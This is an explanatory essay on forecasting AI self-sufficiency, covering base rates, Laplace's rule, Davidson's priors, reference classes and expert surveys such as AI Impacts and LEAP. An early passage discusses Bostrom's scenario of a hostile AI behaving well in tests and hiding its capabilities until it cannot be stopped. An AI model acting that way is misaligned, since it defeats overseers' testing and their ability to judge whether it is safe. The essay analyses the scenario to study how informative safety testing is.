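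The calculation is easy to abuse. With a large enough loss, such as human extinction, even a minute probability seems to justify almost any expense. Danaher says in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* that an infinitesimal probability of catastrophe shouldn't be enough, though 5 or 10% might be. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of tipping points. They think such work distracts regulators from harms that AI is already causing. The formula should count this distraction as a downside, and anyone who leaves it out will set the threshold too low. They also say that these futures can't be proven or disproven, only judged more or less plausible. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because the decision only requires judging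 whether the probability is above or below a particular figure.

That judgement should be able to change as evidence comes in, and Danaher worries about arguments that prevent this. He compares them to sceptical theism, a position in the philosophy of religion. Some philosophers argue that apparently pointless suffering is evidence against a good God. Sceptical theists answer that humans know too little to tell whether any suffering is really pointless, so no case of suffering could count against God's existence.

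Danaher finds a similar argument in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. We might try to make sure an advanced AI is safe by testing it in a closed environment and releasing it only after it has behaved well many times. Bostrom replies that an AI with hostile goals would have reason to behave well until it was too strong to stop, and might also hide how capable it was. If so, good behaviour is no evidence of safety. Danaher sees two uncomfortable conclusions and doesn't choose between them. Either the argument is absurd, like refusing to believe the sun will rise tomorrow because past sunrises prove nothing, or we should be far more frightened than Bostrom is and stop AI research altogether.

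Bostrom's reply implies that a safe AI and a hostile one are equally likely to behave well in tests, which is a likelihood ratio of 1. Passing the tests would then be no reason for either less fear or more. But the ratio is exactly 1 only if the hostile AI never makes a mistake. If it had an independent 2% chance of giving itself away in each test, it would get through 100 tests undetected only about 13% of the time, and a clean record would be about 7.5 times as likely from a safe AI as from a hostile one. How informative the tests are depends on how good the AI is at deception, which researchers can investigate.

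People who say that AI will always need us can protect their view from evidence in the same way. Each time a machine takes over a job, they can answer that a person built the machine or could still switch it off. If they would give that answer whatever happened, no amount of automation could make them less confident, and we can learn nothing from their confidence about what machines can do. This matters for precautions. If no result could bring the probability below the threshold for a ban, a ban that was justified in 2027 would still seem justified in 2060, however the machines had behaved in the meantime. It is better to agree on what results would end a ban before it starts.

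## What can base rates say about an event that has never happened?

A base rate is how often something has happened in a class of comparable cases, and the obvious way to calculate one is to divide successes by attempts. People have been trying to build AGI since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field. If 2026 counts as another failure, that makes seventy years of attempts with no successes, or a base rate of zero. But every event had a base rate of zero before it first happened, so a record without successes doesn't show that success is impossible.

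Seventy failures limit how likely success can have been. If the chance had been 10% every year, seventy straight failures would occur less than once in a thousand times. At 4.2% a year they would occur about one time in twenty, and at 1% about half the time. A yearly chance of 1% therefore fits the record well, but so do 0.01% and zero. Over the next decade, 1% a year adds up to almost 10%, while 0.01% adds up to a tenth of a percent. We can't tell from the record which of these is right, so the forecast depends heavily on what we believed before the attempts began.

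### Laplace's rule for a run of failures

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered the same problem in reverse. Someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past three days shouldn't be certain that it will rise tomorrow. Laplace assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise and that, before any evidence, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without. After N sunrises in a row, the chance of another is (N + 1) / (N + 2).

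For AI, the real observations are failures. Suppose we begin with one imaginary success and b imaginary failures, then add n years in which researchers failed. The chance that next year also fails is (b + n) / (b + n + 1). If it does, we have one more failure to count, so the chance of failure in the year after is (b + n + 1) / (b + n + 2). Multiplying these fractions over m years, each denominator cancels the numerator that follows it. The chance of m more failures is then (b + n) / (b + n + m), and the chance of a success at some point in those m years is:

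m / (b + n + m)

Laplace's assumption makes b equal to 1. More generally, if we think the first year of trying had a chance p of success, b is 1/p − 1, so a first-year chance of 1 in 300 gives 299 imaginary failures.

The 1 in 300 figure comes from Davidson's (2021) *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the report behind Karnofsky's starting probabilities. The two assumptions give very different results when applied to the seventy years from 1956 to 2026 and the ten years after.

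| | Laplace's prior | First-year chance of 1 in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI in the first ten years of trying | 91% | 3.2% |
| Chance of seventy failures in a row | 1.4% | 81% |
| Chance of AGI in the next year, after seventy failures | 1 in 72 | 1 in 370 |
| Chance of AGI in the next ten years, after seventy failures | 12.3% | 2.6% |

Both columns use the same seventy failures, so the difference between 12.3% and 2.6% comes entirely from the starting assumption. Laplace's prior gave the researchers of 1956 an even chance of finishing within a year, which nobody familiar with ambitious research would accept. Seventy failures have cut that yearly chance by a factor of 36, and it is still too high. Someone who started at 1 in 300 already expected a long wait, so the same failures barely change their estimate.

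The failures also favor the assumption of 1 in 300, because they were nearly 58 times as probable under it as under the other assumption. A reader who thought the two equally likely in 1956 should now be about 98% confident in 1 in 300.

The formula rules out "never" before we look at any evidence, because m / (b + n + m) approaches 100% as m grows. This matters for anyone who thinks AI will always need people. To allow for "never", Davidson reserves some of the initial probability for AGI being impossible. Suppose we reserve 20%. Seventy failures then raise the probability of "impossible" to only about 24% if the first-year chance was 1 in 300, but to about 95% with Laplace's prior. So a long run of failures is strong evidence for "never" only if we expected AGI to be easy to build. The two ten-year forecasts also change order, with Laplace's falling to 0.7% and the other only to 2.0%.

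### Davidson's estimate

Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and was told each year only how much effort people were putting into AI and whether they had built AGI yet. He asks what that person should have believed in 2021. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost.

He puts the first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, based on four classes of cases. The right-hand column below gives the formula's results for his figures with seventy failures.

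| Class | First-year chance | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1 in 300 (cautious) to 1 in 50 (optimistic) | 2.6% to 7.8% |
| Important technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 | Below 5.6% |
| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Below 4.8% |
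| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | 4.0% |

Davidson finds the ambitious technologies most informative. He lists eleven successful scientific and technological efforts, which took a median of 75 years, and lowers his estimate because the list leaves out failures. The limit of 1 in 100 comes from applying the method to other technologies. If ten transformative technologies were under development in 2020 and each had a high yearly chance of success, we would expect several per decade, far more than we get. He has the best data for mathematical conjectures but doubts that proving one is much like building AGI. He considers all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person's estimate could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

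So far a "trial" has meant a calendar year, but a year in which a few dozen people worked on AI surely counts for less than one in which tens of thousands did. In a second version, Davidson counts each 1% increase in the total years researchers have worked on AI as a trial. Overall American research effort grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, while the number of AI papers had recently been growing by about 11% a year. A year of 11% growth contains roughly two and a half times as many 1% steps as a year of 4.3% growth, so we can treat it as two and a half ordinary years. The 64 years to 2020 then become 160, the 16 years to 2036 become 40, and the formula gives 40 / (299 + 160 + 40), or 8%, compared with 4% when counting calendar years.

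In a third version, he counts each 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. Between 1956 and 2020 the price of computing fell by a factor of about 100 billion, and spending on the largest systems had begun to rise quickly. This version gives about 15%. Davidson gives each of the three versions 30% of the initial weight and leaves 10% for AGI being impossible. After adjusting the weights for the failures up to 2020, he gets the figures that Karnofsky used as priors: 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

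### What has changed since 2021

These figures are more than five years old. Davidson calculated in advance that if nobody had built AGI by 2025, his 8% estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 should fall to 4.6%, because fewer years would remain and there would be more failures to count.

That calculation used his forecasts of how fast effort would grow, and some were too low. In his cautious case, the most expensive training run up to 2036 would use $100 million of computing. In 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train.

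It's tempting to conclude that faster growth must raise the forecast, but growth that has already happened only adds to the failures. What raises the forecast is growth still to come. The version that counts researchers' work makes this easy to see:

- If effort keeps growing by 11% a year, as it did before 2020, the chance of AGI in the ten years to the end of 2036 is about 5%.
- If effort has grown by 23% a year since 2020 and continues to do so, the chance is about 9%.
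- If effort grew by 23% a year from 2020 to 2026 and then slows to the ordinary 4.3%, the chance is about 2%.

The 23% is a made-up example, but any fast growth would produce the same pattern. A reader who expects AI investment to collapse should therefore have a lower forecast than Davidson's, and one who expects the boom to continue could have a higher one.

The method also leaves out everything AI has learned to do. It counts the years since 2020 as six more failures, just as it would if GPT-3 were still the best system. Davidson left this evidence out on purpose because he wanted a starting point that people could add it to. That was sensible in 2021, but the more AI has changed since then, the less a forecast made today should rely on his number.

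### Objections to the calculation

One objection is that AGI was less likely in 1957 than in 1970, since researchers had to solve many problems first. Davidson tested this by splitting AGI into separate tasks that researchers must all complete. With a hundred tasks, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 6.9% when he counted calendar years. It rose because he kept the overall chance of success in the first hundred years the same, so lowering the chance in the early years raised it in the later ones.

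The estimate falls sharply if we know that several separate problems are still unsolved. In Davidson's example, each remaining problem starts with Laplace's generous first-year chance of 50%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 20% with one problem remaining, 4% with two, 0.8% with three and 0.03% with five. By 2120, the chance is 61% with one problem but only 8% with five.

AI depends on people for data, research, physical work, checking, and permission and money. These five dependencies are related. An AI that became much better at research might use that ability to improve its robots and check its own work, and a company that no longer needed expert graders would have more money for both. Treating the five as independent gives a tiny probability that AI will stop needing people in the next decade, but Davidson himself calls the assumption of independence aggressive. The forecast for 2036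 varies by a factor of more than 600 between complete independence and a single shared solution, and we can't use base rates to determine where in that range we are.

Others worry that the same method would give a significant probability to finding the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that the inputs would differ, because alchemists started much earlier, hardly anyone is looking now and we have better reasons to think the stone is impossible. This is a good reply, but it shows how much the result depends on the inputs. He acknowledges that his judgements might not change much if the definition of AGI were slightly more demanding. His main reason for not choosing a tiny first-year chance was that AGI is the central aim of a scientific field. Self-sufficient AI is considerably harder than AGI and has never been such an aim, so his 8% is probably too high a starting point for self-sufficient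 AI by 2036.

Counting the years before 1956 lowers the forecast for AGI by 2036, but how much depends on how those years are weighted. A defender of "always" might start the count in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since the beginning of civilisation. If every year counts equally, thousands of failures bring the chance down to about 0.2%. But a year in ancient Egypt saw far less technological progress than a year in the twentieth century. When Davidson weights the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, all the time before 1956 counts as only 139 to 220 modern years. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the forecast then falls from 4.2% to about 3%.

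He also warns against the popular shortcut of assuming that something which has lasted Y years will probably last about another Y. Nobody would expect a month-old building to come down next month, because we know how long buildings usually last. The argument that "machines have always needed people, so they will for a very long time" has the same weakness, because it is based only on the length of the record and not on whatever else we know about machines.

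### One event, many classes

Davidson got different answers from his four classes, and he could have chosen others. This is the reference class problem. A fifty-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons belongs to the classes of fifty-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners, and each has a different death rate. If we narrow the class until he is its only member, we have no past deaths from which to calculate a rate.

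The philosopher Alan Hájek, who later reviewed Davidson's report, argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that this problem affects all the main theories of probability. People often associate it only with theories that define probability as a frequency. A theory that defines probability as a degree of belief, for instance, can avoid the problem by allowing any consistent set of beliefs, but then it doesn't help us decide what to believe, which is why we wanted a probability. Hájek's solution is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. The man has one probability of dying this year given that he smokes, and another given that he smokes and runs, but no single probability that is independent of such conditions.

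On this view, AI ceasing to need people has no single base rate. The rate depends on whether we treat it as a research goal, a case of automation, or a change in how the economy grows. The problem is worse for unprecedented events, because no class contains a close match. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for a related question, the risk of catastrophe from superhuman AGI, while acknowledging that such AGI is in a real sense unprecedented.

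Some people hope to escape these choices by taking "the outside view", which means judging a case by similar cases and ignoring its particular details. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, complained in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people use the phrase for too many things. It used to mean taking a base rate from a reference class, but it has come to include extending a trend, deferring to experts, drawing an analogy, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting anything that sounds weird. Studies showing that base rates improve forecasts then seem to support all of these methods, even though most of them weren't tested in those studies. He advises people to drop the phrase and name the method they are using.

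The early history of AI supports him. Armstrong and colleagues find an implicit outside view behind the confidence of the Dartmouth organisers, who had solved many difficult problems by building simple models and improving them, and thought intelligence looked like another such problem. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus also took an outside view. He saw that AI projects tended to have early successes, make lofty claims and then run into unexpected difficulties, and he correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade. We can't choose between the two forecasts just by preferring the outside view, because the organisers applied it by grouping AI with their own past work and Dreyfus by grouping it with earlier AI projects.

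### Four lists and how people made them

People who doubt that machines will replace us often cite a count by the economist James Bessen. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), he traced what had happened by 2010 to the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 United States census. Many had shrunk or changed. Some had disappeared because people stopped wanting the service, as with boarding-house keepers, or because a technology became obsolete, as with telegraph operators. Only one occupation, elevator operator, had disappeared mainly because of automation, a rate of about 0.4% in sixty years.

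Bessen's list has the great advantage that the Census Bureau wrote it in 1950, without knowing which jobs would survive. But an occupation stays on the list as long as anybody does the job, so machines could take over 95% of the work without changing the count. The list also includes jobs that people kept because their labor was cheap or because customers liked them, so it measures how often automation removed people, not how often it could have. And the 270 results aren't good evidence about a technology that might affect all the occupations together, just as a town that lost one house in 270 to fire over sixty years could still be at risk from a forest fire.

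People who expect machines to replace us prefer a different list, of things that somebody said AI would never do and that it then did. The list includes only claims that turned out to be wrong. Nobody can add the correct ones, because no amount of waiting can confirm that AI will never do something. Without the total number of claims, we can't calculate a failure rate.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including learning from experience, using words properly, doing something really new, falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. He suspected that people had generalized from the thousands of machines they had seen, all of them ugly and limited, which amounts to using a base rate. Machines now learn from experience and use words properly, and this year's mathematics makes it hard to deny that they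 do new things. It is still as hard as it was in 1950 to settle whether a machine could enjoy strawberries. Several of the claims we can check have failed and none has been proved right, which is a reason to distrust confident claims that AI can't do some particular task.

A record of failed claims about single tasks is a weaker reason to distrust "AI will always need people" than to distrust another claim about a single task, because "AI will always need people" is true if even one essential task still needs them. Suppose AI has a 98% chance of eventually managing each of Globaia's 109 supply-chain stages alone, and the stages are independent. The chance that AI manages all 109 is only about 11%. The stages probably aren't independent, so the true figure should be higher, but the record on single tasks still can't simply be applied to all of them together.

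Sceptics, too, can cite a list of failures, in their case forecasts that AI was about twenty years away. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and the forecasts that had already failed followed the same pattern as those whose dates hadn't yet passed. This is a good reason to give little weight to a forecast of "twenty years" today.

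A list of failed AGI forecasts is very weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. Until somebody builds AGI, every forecast whose date has passed must have failed, whether AGI arrives in 2030, in 2300 or never. The list might lower our confidence in a forecaster who uses the same reasoning as the people on it. That would move our estimate back towards our prior, which could be high or low.

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three periods of steady growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. In each period, output grew by a factor of a few hundred before a new way of growing took over, and growth was roughly a hundred times as fast as in the period before. If the pattern holds, another jump could come within a century or so, after which the economy would double in days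 or weeks instead of years. Hanson said the data only weakly suggested this.

Hanson's caution was justified, since three periods have only two jumps between them. He also had to decide, after seeing the data, what counts as a period. Someone who gave writing or the printing press its own period would get different dates. Both earlier jumps left the economy with far more human workers than before, and a third might do the same. So even a reader who fully accepts Hanson's pattern has no base rate for an economy that stops needing people.

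Someone could thus cite Bessen for a probability near zero, the failed "never" claims for a probability near 100%, the failed forecasts for "not soon", and Hanson for "probably this century". Averaging the four would be pointless because they measure different things and were compiled in different ways.

### Testing a reference class

A class is useful only if whatever produced its past results is also at work in the new case. Davidson's class of ambitious technologies meets this test fairly well, since its successes came from funded researchers working on a hard problem for decades, and AGI might too. Mathematical conjectures show how a shared cause can disappear. Armstrong and colleagues chose the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a problem that needs new insight, which makes it very hard to predict when it will be solved. Bernhard Riemann published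 it in 1859, and a proof made with AI settled it in November 2026. The gap of 167 years is almost exactly the median wait implied by a first-year chance of 1 in 170. But that rate came from human mathematicians working without AI, so it would be a poor guide to how long the next conjecture will remain unproved. Any base rate drawn from human research will have the same weakness if AI does a growing share of the work.

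Armstrong and colleagues also test Hanson's periods of growth the way they tested Kurzweil's curve, by imagining small changes in history. Climate or geography might have confined early humans to a few regions and changed when farming began. The industrial revolution might have come much later if Europe had lacked large deposits of coal. If so, the timing of the jumps was partly luck, and the next one need not follow the earlier pattern.

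The check can also reveal unstated assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that Moore's law may depend on a free market, because Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones. They present the check as a way to find where people disagree, not to refute a model. It is limited because we have to guess what else could have happened. Passing the check also doesn't make evidence informative. The list of failed AGI forecasts passes perfectly, because in any history without AGI, every forecast that had come due would have failed, but it gives us almost no information about when AGI will arrive.

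A base rate also depends on who chose the cases and when. People who choose cases after seeing the results can produce nearly any rate they want, often without meaning to. They can guard against this by writing down a rule for what belongs in the class before looking up the outcomes, as the Census Bureau unintentionally did for Bessen. Davidson proposes doing this for his own method. Someone would list the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, apply his formula to each using only what was known then, and check whether about a fifth of those rated at 20% arrived.

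## How much is expert opinion worth here?

Base rates leave a lot to judgement, so one option is to ask people who know the field and adopt their answer. Thousands of AI researchers, economists and forecasters have now given dates for when machines will match human workers. How much to trust those dates depends partly on whether experts tend to be good at this kind of question.

### When experts judge well

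Studies have found that the quality of expert judgement depends mainly on the task. The psychologist James Shanteau listed ten features of tasks that tend to go with good or poor performance, and Armstrong and colleagues used his list to assess forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. The last column below shows how the list applies to the question of when AI will stop needing people.

| Experts do well | Experts do badly | When will AI stop needing people? |
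|---|---|---|
| The thing they judge stays the same | It keeps changing | Badly: AI changes from month to month |
| They judge things | They judge behaviour | Mixed: robots are things, but investors and governments affect the answer too |
| They agree about what they are looking at | They disagree | Badly: they disagree even about what AI can do today |
| The problem is fairly predictable | It is less predictable | Badly |
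| People expect some errors | People expect few errors | Well: nobody expects an exact date |
| The task repeats | The task is unique | Badly: there is only one case to judge |
| They get feedback | They get none | Badly: the answer may be decades away |
| Objective analysis is available | Only subjective analysis is available | Mixed: we have figures for computing power and robot sales, but none for how close AI is to managing alone |
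| The problem divides into parts | It doesn't divide | Mixed: forecasters can take data, research and physical work separately, but these affect one another |
| Decision aids are common | They are rare | Mostly badly: a few models exist, and they give very different dates |

Feedback is especially important. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and over a career gets thousands of chances to correct bad habits. Someone who predicts that AI will need people until 2060 gets one result, which may come after they retire. Armstrong and colleagues found that only one row of the table clearly favours forecasts of AI's arrival, because everybody expects these forecasts to be somewhat wrong.

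Experts can improve their chances of being right by dividing the question into smaller ones. An engineer who has spent years repairing turbines might give a useful estimate of when a robot could replace a turbine blade, even if she has no idea when AI could do without people altogether. It also helps to know whether a step requires hard work or a new idea. Project managers are often quite good at estimating how long other people's projects will take, but it is much harder to predict when somebody will have a new idea. Building ten million robots from a working design is mostly hard work, while designing a robot hand that can do everything a human hand can do may require a new idea. If it does, even a leading roboticist's estimate of when it will happen could be wrong by decades.

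### One survey, two dates

The largest survey of AI researchers shows how much their answers can depend on the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the survey in October 2023.

Some respondents were asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others were asked about "full automation of labor", which arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents to both questions were told to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether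 automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

| Survey | Every task: 50% chance by | Every occupation: 50% chance by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In three surveys in a row, the forecast date for full automation of labour was more than sixty years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence. On a literal reading, full automation can't come later, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. AI Impacts divided the questions among respondents at random, so a difference between the two groups is unlikely to explain the gap.

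Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but they suggest several. Respondents may not think of tasks and occupations as closely connected. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". That could explain some delay, but it could explain seventy years only if respondents thought a very long disruption was likely. The order of the questions seems a better explanation. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Somebody who has just done that will probably give a later date than somebody who has been thinking about folding laundry. Some respondents may also have pictured tasks as desk work and occupations as including physical work.

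The gap is much smaller at the early end, where researchers gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and a 10% chance of machines doing every occupation by 2037. They agree much more about whether automation could come soon than about when it probably will.

AI Impacts calculated these dates by fitting a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, averaging the curves, and finding the year when the average reached 50%. Those curves, gamma distributions, always approach 100% eventually, so they can't represent the view that full automation may never happen. About half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For them, a date 93 years away comes from extending a curve well past any period they were asked about.

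The other half named the years by which they thought the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. This change of format alone moved the 50% date for every task from 34 years away to 17. As a third method, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area had advanced since they started working in it. Extending that progress gave a median of 19 years.

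Neither of the survey's milestones matches self-sufficient AI. Self-sufficiency could come before either one, because machines could keep their own power stations and chip factories going while doing some of the work worse than people would, or at greater cost, and without being good at unrelated jobs such as teaching toddlers. But it could also come later, because Ajeya Cotra's test requires that the robots and factories already exist, while both milestones concern only what somebody could build. The answers are also three years old. AI Impacts has since begun a fourth survey, and there is reason to expect different results, because in the fourteen months between the second and third surveys the date for every task moved 13 years closer and the date for every occupation moved 48 years closer.

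### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions about AI every month. The panel's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also has 60 superforecasters, who were very accurate in past forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

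In April and May 2026, panellists forecast when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks.

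The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert's date for it is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they don't imply an even chance of AGI by 2050. After allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the experts' figures imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, passing 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying one median by another. The definition also leaves out physical work entirely, so a system could meet it while depending on people for every mine, power line and chip factory.

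The question is about what the panel will agree on because somebody has to decide whether AGI has arrived before anyone can score the forecasts. An earlier question of this kind, from the first round in 2025, caused a dispute. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match. The average prediction for "rapid" was 23%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's white paper, originally presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

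In a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. For example, a forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote might be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how large the difference could be. In a simplified version of the example, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share she expects is

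0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

The institute scores answers by the square of their error, so her best answer is 36%. If it scored them by the size of the error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case. Neither figure is her own probability. Few people would do this calculation during a long survey, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted that he had given his own probability instead. We therefore can't tell what the average of 23% measures.

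The institute corrected the white paper and its announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the format, saying that people in 2030 may still disagree about which scenario came true and that the panel's vote makes it possible to score the forecasts. One of the white paper's authors added that even a panellist who would call progress rapid whatever happened gives useful information, since he has to predict what everyone else will say. The author also said the error didn't have a large effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report. titotal would have asked panellists for their own probability before asking about the panel.

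The 2026 AGI question is better because it asks for a probability that most panellists will agree AGI has arrived, but the answer still depends on beliefs about both AI and the panel. Someone who was 88% sure of AGI this century, but thought the panel had a 10% chance of being wrong whether or not AGI had arrived, would answer about 80%.

Bouchard's other objection was that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious. In it, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots load the dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard guessed that the chance of this much progress by the end of 2030 was less than one in a thousand. A white paper author replied that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. Based on Shanteau's list, we should expect poor forecasts from people who disagree this much about the present.

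### The misread column

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reported that AI experts and non-experts make much the same predictions about when AI will arrive, a result that favors people who distrust experts. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the finding in 2014. Excluding predicted dates after 2100, they gave a standard deviation of 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 years for non-experts'.

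But the finding came from a mistake. Katja Grace, who also led the survey of AI researchers, noticed that the public spreadsheet of 95 predictions didn't record who was an expert. Grace explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column labelled "expert authority", which recorded how a person had arrived at a prediction. It seems to have marked experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts, so experts who gave a model or an argument would have been counted as non-experts. The column marked 62 predictions and left 33 unmarked, which matches the paper's numbers of experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was probably what had happened.

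Some people, such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, therefore counted as experts for one prediction and non-experts for another. These duplicates were only a little over 10% of the data, but several other people also seemed to be in the wrong group.

Armstrong then divided the predictions by the kind of person who had made them.

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI more than 75 years away |
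|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

He warned that the data were very sparse, but the groups look quite different. People working on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. Dates about twenty years away are still popular after the correction, except among people outside all three fields. The correction doesn't affect the argument from Shanteau's list, which never depended on the spreadsheet.

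Neither the original 2012 comparison nor its correction measured accuracy. The original result, that experts and non-experts gave the same dates, came from a misread column, so it doesn't prove that AI expertise is worthless for forecasting. Even if the dates had matched, both groups might have been right. The correction shows that the dates differed, but it doesn't show that the experts' dates were better.

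### Who counts as an expert

It's unclear which experts to ask about whether AI will keep needing people. AI researchers know most about whether models can learn without new human data, but they may know little about industries such as quartz mining. Roboticists know more about physical work. Economists study whether companies will pay for automation once it is possible, and good forecasters have practice at turning uncertain evidence into probabilities. Grace and colleagues, who surveyed AI researchers, acknowledge that their respondents might lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of forecasts from five kinds of expert, concludes that there are "only different groups of experts with different weaknesses".

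*Introducing LEAP* compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs on each question about AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. Individuals disagreed a great deal, but knowing their profession didn't help much in predicting their answers. None of the four groups consists of roboticists or people who run factories, who might know the most about the physical work that Cotra and Timothy B. Lee argue about.

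A famous name makes it harder to judge a forecast fairly, because we tend to assume that someone brilliant at one thing is good at others. Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that the same prediction came from the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber. If the prediction then seems much less convincing, it was persuasive mostly because of who made it.

Selection is another problem. AGI researchers may have good reasons to think AGI is near, but people who think it is centuries away mostly choose other careers. We would therefore expect AGI researchers to give early dates even if they had no special knowledge.

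Many of them also make money from AI. In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared the views of 1,334 employees with those of 10,980 US adults (NDTV, *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*). *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. In a second survey of the public in September, the figure was 44%. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while US workers expected 28%. The median Anthropic employee expected AI to do 95% of the work of building a new model by the end of that year (IT之家, *Anthropic 内部调查*).

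Anthropic's employees and the public largely agreed about what AI can do now. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* says that about a quarter of each group thought today's AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. But nine in ten employees expected this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Between 19% and 40% of the public, depending on the task, said AI would never be able to do it, while no more than 2% of staff said so about any task.

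Familiarity with AI explains some of the difference. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expected it to manage at least seven of the survey's eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never tried it. Among Anthropic's staff, 96% expected this. Staff can also try models before their release, and people who have watched several generations improve may have learned something about how fast the next will. Peter McCrory, an economist at the company, says Anthropic is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so what happens there could show what is coming elsewhere.

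Selection and money could also produce these answers. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to join Anthropic, and the company's value depends largely on what investors think AI will be able to do. As an invented example, suppose such strong agreement among staff has a 90% chance of occurring if a Nobel-level discovery is coming by 2030, and a 60% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which would raise a reader's estimate of the chance of such a discovery from 40% to 50%. The 1,334 employees have the same employer, see the same models and talk to each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 1,334 independent people would be.

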